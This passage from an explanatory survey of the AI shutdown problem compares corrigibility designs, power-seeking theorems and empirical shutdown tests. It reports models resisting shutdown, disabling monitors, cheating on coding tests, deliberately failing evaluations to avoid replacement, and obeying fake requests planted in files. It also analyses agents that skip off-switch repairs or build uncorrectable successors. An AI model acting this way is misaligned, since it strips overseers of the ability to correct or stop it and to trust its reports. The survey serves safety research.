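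Other agents can also undermine designs that rely on resistance making the agent worse off. Suppose a company that benefits from the paperclip agent's work gives it two paperclips for resisting. Resisting now yields 2 in the shorter life and 4 in the longer one, compared with 1 and 3 for allowing shutdown, so a neutral agent resists. The corrigibility transformation gives the agent a free option to refuse, so it doesn't need to interfere to protect its goal, but a large enough reward for cutting the wire would still make cutting the better choice.

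Hudson's performance guarantee can fail for a different reason when other agents are present, because they may treat an agent differently once they know it accepts updates. Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with such an agent, but a rival with access to the update channel might use it to take over the agent.

### Repairs and successors

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone and, in Thorstad's summary of their requirements, also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

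Suppose the wire to the coffee robot's off-switch has frayed by accident, and repairing it would take a minute. Under utility indifference, the robot evaluates both choices as though nobody will press the switch. Repairing the wire is worth 9 and leaving it broken is worth 10, so the robot leaves it broken. The same calculation kept the robot from cutting the wire earlier. If the repair took no time, the robot would be indifferent between repairing the wire and leaving it broken.

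The other designs also give the robot no reason to repair the switch. A safely interruptible learner aims for the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that policy doesn't need a working switch. Neutrality rules out the repair, since the robot would be giving something up to make a shorter life more likely. The corrigibility transformation gives a reward of 9 for the repair and 10 for continuing with the coffee, and the bonus for accepting shutdown is the same in both cases, so the robot skips the repair. Designers would have to include repairs in the robot's ordinary task.

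Almost the same argument applies to successors. If fitting a successor with a receiver for the shutdown signal takes an extra minute, an indifferent agent leaves it out. If people then pressed the button, the original would shut down but its successor would keep working. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too, so it would not count this as a shutdown, but that definition doesn't give the agent a reason to build successors that meet it.

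Thornley relies on the practical point that an AI can copy itself exactly, and that a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. Building a different agent with the same abilities would probably require training, which is harder than copying and more likely to be noticed. These obstacles make a dangerous successor less likely, but a very simple machine might be enough to guard a shutdown button.

Hudson extends the transformation to penalise any action that creates an agent without the same property, with a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. The extended version also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its successors and rewards it for accepting the updates, so it loses nothing by making the successors correctable. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create agents without the property. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could include training a neural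 network on a goal that resists correction, but leaves a full definition for later work.

### Changes to the agent itself

Self-modification adds an easier way for the shutdown button to stop working. As the previous section explained, a realistic agent has no reason to reject a successor that behaves badly only in situations the agent gives no weight to. Utility indifference makes the agent give no weight to anything that happens after the button is pressed, so deleting its shutdown routine to run slightly faster is a gain by its own utility function.

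In safe interruptibility, both the learning rule and the rule that carries out interruptions are outside the modelled world, so the agent can't change either. Hudson points out that Orseau and Armstrong's approach needs a state space that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. The guarantee would not apply to an embedded learner that could edit its learning rule.

A neutral agent can disagree with its later self. In the example with the news, the agent wants to make sure in advance that it will resist shutdown if the news is good, but once good news arrives, it won't give up anything to resist. Like the agent with inconsistent discounting in the previous section, it has a reason to change itself before its preferences shift. Thornley calls this a concern but replies, as he does about the robot, that such changes are likely to be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that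 the easiest ones will probably be obvious. He expects that an agent that could make them freely and secretly would mostly choose to shut itself down unless the news was extremely good.

Hudson proves that the corrigibility transformation gives an agent no reason to tamper with its goal or with the system that evaluates its actions. The agent receives the reward for an action before carrying out the action, so tampering comes too late to increase that reward. This holds even if the agent has learned to value the reward signal itself.

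But the result doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the transformation. Its reward depends on how well the original goal would be met if the agent pursued it from now on. That value is the same whether the agent keeps the transformed goal or returns to the original, provided the switch itself doesn't lower it. The agent could therefore discard the transformation by accident, just as an ignorant agent could lose its goal, and the original goal would then give it a reason to refuse the next update.

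### What the designs cost

Thorstad argues that some technical solutions to the shutdown problem make agents much less useful, and calls this a high safety tax. His example comes from work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have Thornley's preferences. In a small grid, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that extends it. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins, but the trained agent presses it only about half the time. We can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game.

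He compares the agent to someone who argues that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and who ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. He says the taxpayer's argument is a mistake because the taxpayer would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a longer life and a shorter one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

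That reply defends the agent's rationality, but the user may still lose a lot. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants its user to have more money can work and earn $1, or steal $2. It has a 99 per cent chance of staying on and earning another $100 if it works, but only a 1 per cent chance if it steals. A neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether the agent is shut down early or stays on. Its user can then expect about $3 instead of $100.

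Thornley accepts this drawback and calls the behaviour reckless. He replies that people can shut down the agent and retrain it to care about not stealing. That helps only if people notice the damage and can survive it. The coin-flipping in Thorstad's grid is less of a problem outside training, where an agent almost never knows how long it will last and so doesn't choose its lifespan at random. It can also make long-term investments, because under Thornley's extension of Neutrality it adds up its expected utilities for all the possible lifespans. Designers can choose how much weight each lifespan receives, but the agent ignores its own power to make a lifespan more likely.

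Thorstad makes this criticism only of this design, and the others lose performance in different situations. Suppose the coffee robot is almost certain that someone will switch it off at the end of this minute. It can deliver a cup now, or set up a machine that would let it deliver three cups in the next minute. Under both utility indifference and the corrigibility transformation, the robot evaluates the choice as though the shutdown won't happen, so it sets up the machine and nobody gets any coffee. This is compatible with Hudson's theorem, which guarantees equal performance only until someone requests an update.

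Whether such drawbacks are acceptable depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved maths problems after a warning that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. Three (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that clear requests may solve much of the problem. However, the experiment involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence of how an agent with a strong reason to continue would behave.

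Hudson tested the transformation on three other language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases with only the original goal and in 1 per cent with the transformed goal. However, they still cheated in 92 per cent of cases with the transformed goal, compared with 87 per cent before.

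## Do the results hold for agents that are not optimal?

Most of the agents discussed so far choose the best action available to them, which no real system always does. Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. Turner and Tadepalli then showed that the counting argument holds under a much weaker condition than optimality.

They treat a decision procedure as anything that takes a set of parameters and returns a choice. The parameters could be the utilities that an agent assigns to outcomes, or the reward function that designers use to train it. Let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from the set $A$ when its parameters are $\theta$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameters turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

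$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\; p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

If $n$ rearrangements do this and their results never coincide, then at least $n$ times as many permuted variants favour $B$ as favour $A$. The proof is the swap argument behind the scaling rule, and it does not depend on how the procedure reaches its choice.

### Three outcomes and five ways to choose

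In the Pac-Man example, the player either dies or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability of survival for five procedures. Each of the first three rows covers two of the six possible orders, since swapping the cherry and the apple doesn't change that probability.

| Utility of death | Picks the best | Picks the worst | Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | Picks any outcome at random | Always picks death |
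|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The third procedure is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. It favours survival in two of the six variants and is evenly split between survival and death in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli mistakenly write that two-thirds of the variants strictly favour survival here too, but their theorem still holds because it requires only that at least twice as many variants favour survival as favour death, and none favour death.

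The first four averages are equal because a procedure that depends only on utilities and always picks an outcome will pick each outcome equally often over all six variants. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so an agent that tries to get the worst outcome survives as often as one that tries to get the best. The tendency arises because more outcomes involve survival than don't, and it doesn't require the agent to value survival.

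The last two procedures ignore their parameters. Picking any outcome at random favours survival under every setting, so there is nothing to redirect and it is trivially retargetable. A procedure that always picks death can't be redirected, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Bringing about a randomly chosen outcome still takes skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. A player that pressed random buttons might walk into the ghost.

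### Why better training may strengthen the tendency

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to connect retargetability with skill. In a simplified version of their example, a player can finish with either a key from the first room or a sword from a later room, and designers set the reward for each. If the key is worth more, a good learning algorithm trains a player that stays in the first room, and swapping the two rewards makes it train one that leaves. But DQN, an older algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to find the way out, so no choice of rewards will make its player leave.

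Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks. If so, the tendency to keep options open would grow as training improved.

The conclusion also depends on whether the parameters set rewards for outcomes or for actions. Suppose four of the five possible first moves in the game are fatal. If the designers reward the final screen, most reward functions favour the safe move, because a living player can reach far more screens. If they reward the first move itself, and the five rewards are all different, a fatal move is best in four-fifths of the ways to assign those rewards. The theorem applies in both cases but gives opposite conclusions about survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful to designers.

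### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit an agent's training, because training doesn't pick a goal at random from all possible goals. They assume that the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. Its training-compatible goals are all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal.

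Suppose the coffee robot trained in one office and now finds itself in a warehouse, with no way back to any place it knows. It can shut down or stay on. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward its learned goal gives for shutting down, which it receives once, and let $r_w$ be the reward at some place in the warehouse that it can keep returning to. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits it can make there. If shutting down is best and $V$ is above 1, then, with positive rewards,

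$$r_{\text{off}} \;\geq\; V r_w \;>\; r_w$$

If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth $r_w$ and returning to the place is worth $V r_{\text{off}}$, which is more, so the robot stays on. The swapped goal fits the training just as well, because the robot never saw either state during it. If the warehouse has $n$ such places, at most $1/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals strictly favour shutdown. If the robot is also equally likely to learn each of these compatible goals, it will probably stay on.

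The robot has to be patient enough for $V$ to exceed 1. If it reaches a place on the fifth step and every fifth step after that, its discount factor must be above about 0.86. The rewards also can't be negative. If shutting down gives −1, the place gives −2 and $V$ is 10, shutdown is best both before and after the swap, because it ends the losses.

Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions as simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. The most doubtful is that all compatible goals are equally likely. Thorstad objects that this assumes what a model learns in training has no bearing on how it behaves in new situations. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one either.

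Krakovna and Kramar's own example partly supports him. In the game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels that always had a coin at the far end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its designers hadn't intended that goal, so goals compatible with the same training can differ in ways that matter. But the agent had learned a simple rule that carried over from training, rather than an arbitrary value for each unfamiliar screen.

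The theorem can tolerate some inequality between goals. Suppose each swapped goal is at least $w$ times as likely as the shutdown-favouring goal it came from. Then

$$P(\text{shutdown}) \leq \frac{1}{1+nw}$$

With ten places to return to and equally likely goals, the limit is about 9 per cent. If training makes each shutdown-favouring goal 100 times as likely as each of its partners, the limit rises to about 91 per cent, which rules out very little. How strongly training favours some compatible goals over others is an empirical question.

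### Reward need not become the goal

Turner has a more basic doubt about applying these theorems to trained systems. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it preferred the reward signal to the pizza. Turner argues we shouldn't expect training to produce such agents. Reward changes the network during training, and the finished agent may care about pizza, care about something that usually accompanied pizza, or have nothing we could usefully call a goal.

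He later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as the widely used algorithm PPO. An agent trained with these methods could still learn to pursue reward. He warns only against assuming that it will.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to a training method only if rearranging the rewards redirects the trained agent's behavior. Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but still assume that the agent has a goal and acts on it consistently in situations it has never seen.

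### When willingness to shut down survives a change

An agent that accepts shutdown in testing may later face a slightly different environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, model shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave. Suppose every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches one of these states in at most $N$ steps on average, wherever it starts. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal reaches one in at most $N+1$ steps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same rewards and nearly the same chances of leading to similar states.

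The theorem also requires that no other state be too similar to shutdown. For example, a state might give almost no reward but offer a 0.1 per cent chance per step of getting back to work. This is almost indistinguishable from being off, yet an agent that keeps trying will leave after 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". In their counterexample, an arbitrarily small change to the environment makes every route that used to lead to shutdown lead to such a state instead, and no near-optimal policy ever shuts down for good. Because the agent can't reach real shutdown at all, the example describes an agent taking advantage of a faulty off-switch. It doesn't establish that an agent with both options would choose to play dead.

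Shutting down eventually is also a weak form of safety. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching itself off each minute takes 1,000 minutes on average to do so, and it could resist every attempt to stop it before then. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this and add that "sufficiently similar" may mean extremely similar.

Their other theorem needs no reward function and can apply to language models. It treats the model's internal representation of a text as the state and the next piece of text as the action. A small shift in the representation can change the output only by a limited amount, so the probability of shutting down can't fall faster than a certain rate. The theorem requires a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover the self-modifying agents whose small mistakes grow from one successor to the next.

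### Shutdown tests on language models

The best-known early experiment is the maths-problem experiment described in the previous section. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials. In some versions, models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

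Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, traced much of the resistance to shutdown to the wording of the instructions. With an instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84 per cent of trials. In the rest, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 trials, even after they told it that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. In Palisade Research's *shutdown resistance*, an earlier account of the original experiment, clearer instructions had reduced the resistance but not always removed it.

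A reader of the follow-up objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning exactly as the instrumental convergence argument predicts, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning. Someone replied that this narrow reasoning is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might instil. The experiment fits the narrow reasoning well but gives little evidence of the general tendency.

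Two sets of tests covering a wider range of situations appeared in autumn 2026. In October, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' conversations. With seven models, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, this made 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request was genuine by its digital signature.

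The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Some continued even after confirming the signature, and models often explained that the task came first or that the request looked suspicious. In all three collections, models resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled, as we would expect if they mainly resist to finish their work.

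Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without signatures and hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. The table shows results for five of the models on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored genuine requests, with signature check | Ignored requests, without signature check | Obeyed fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
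| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

When requests were unsigned, the models that ignored the most requests were also the hardest to fool, so some apparent resistance is reasonable caution about who is asking.

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported much higher rates. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement. In 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes with 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of the episodes where agents acted this way, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

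Zhang and colleagues designed most of the scenarios to encourage this behaviour, and they counted some mild cases, such as protesting before complying. When they replaced permanent deletion with a restriction in 12 scenarios, the share of episodes in which an agent blocked the needed outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent.

They also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in only one respect. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence, which looks like self-protection. In another pair, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10 per cent of episodes normally, and in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, so in that scenario the agents were mostly protecting the notes.

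### One model through its training

The shutdown tests used finished models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) follows one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of training. The later stages used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding. If optimising for reward generally encourages self-preservation and deception, both should become more common as training continues.

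At each stage, the model responded to the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each response showed such reasoning. Training on people's preferences raised the rate from 25.0 to 38.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning came next, and the rate peaked at 46.1 per cent after 200 steps, then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final model.

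The fall is better supported than the peak. Between the first stage and the end, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 prompts and started on 3. Alparslan and colleagues report slightly different significance levels in different places, but all are below 5 per cent. At the peak, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of responses, so the peak's height is very uncertain. The study measured what the model wrote, not what it would do with tools. For this model, more reinforcement learning didn't steadily increase such reasoning, though training on longer tasks in a richer environment might have a different effect.

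### Why these tests can't settle a claim about most goals

Suppose a theorem implies that two-thirds of a goal's permuted variants favour survival. A model that accepts shutdown may have one of the other variants as its goal, and a model that resists may do so because of an unfinished task or an unclear instruction. Both results are compatible with the theorem, because it is about the whole set of goals and each model has at most one of them.

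Testing more models wouldn't solve this, because models aren't random draws from that set. Developers trained them on similar text and wanted them all to follow instructions. The measured rate also depends on the situations researchers choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro protected itself in 64 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' episodes, but in each of Biyani and colleagues' collections it ignored at most about 1 per cent of the signed requests.

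Experiments can test the assumptions that connect the theorems to real systems. To find out whether a training method is retargetable, researchers could train six agents on a game with three endings, one of them death, assigning the same three rewards to the endings in a different order for each agent. If the agents' choices followed the rewards, four of the six would survive. If all six died, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem wouldn't apply to that method. To test Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, researchers could train many agents that behave identically in training, put them in an unfamiliar place, and count how many shut down. If nearly all made the same choice, and the training rewards didn't cause it, the agents' goals would not be random draws from the compatible set.
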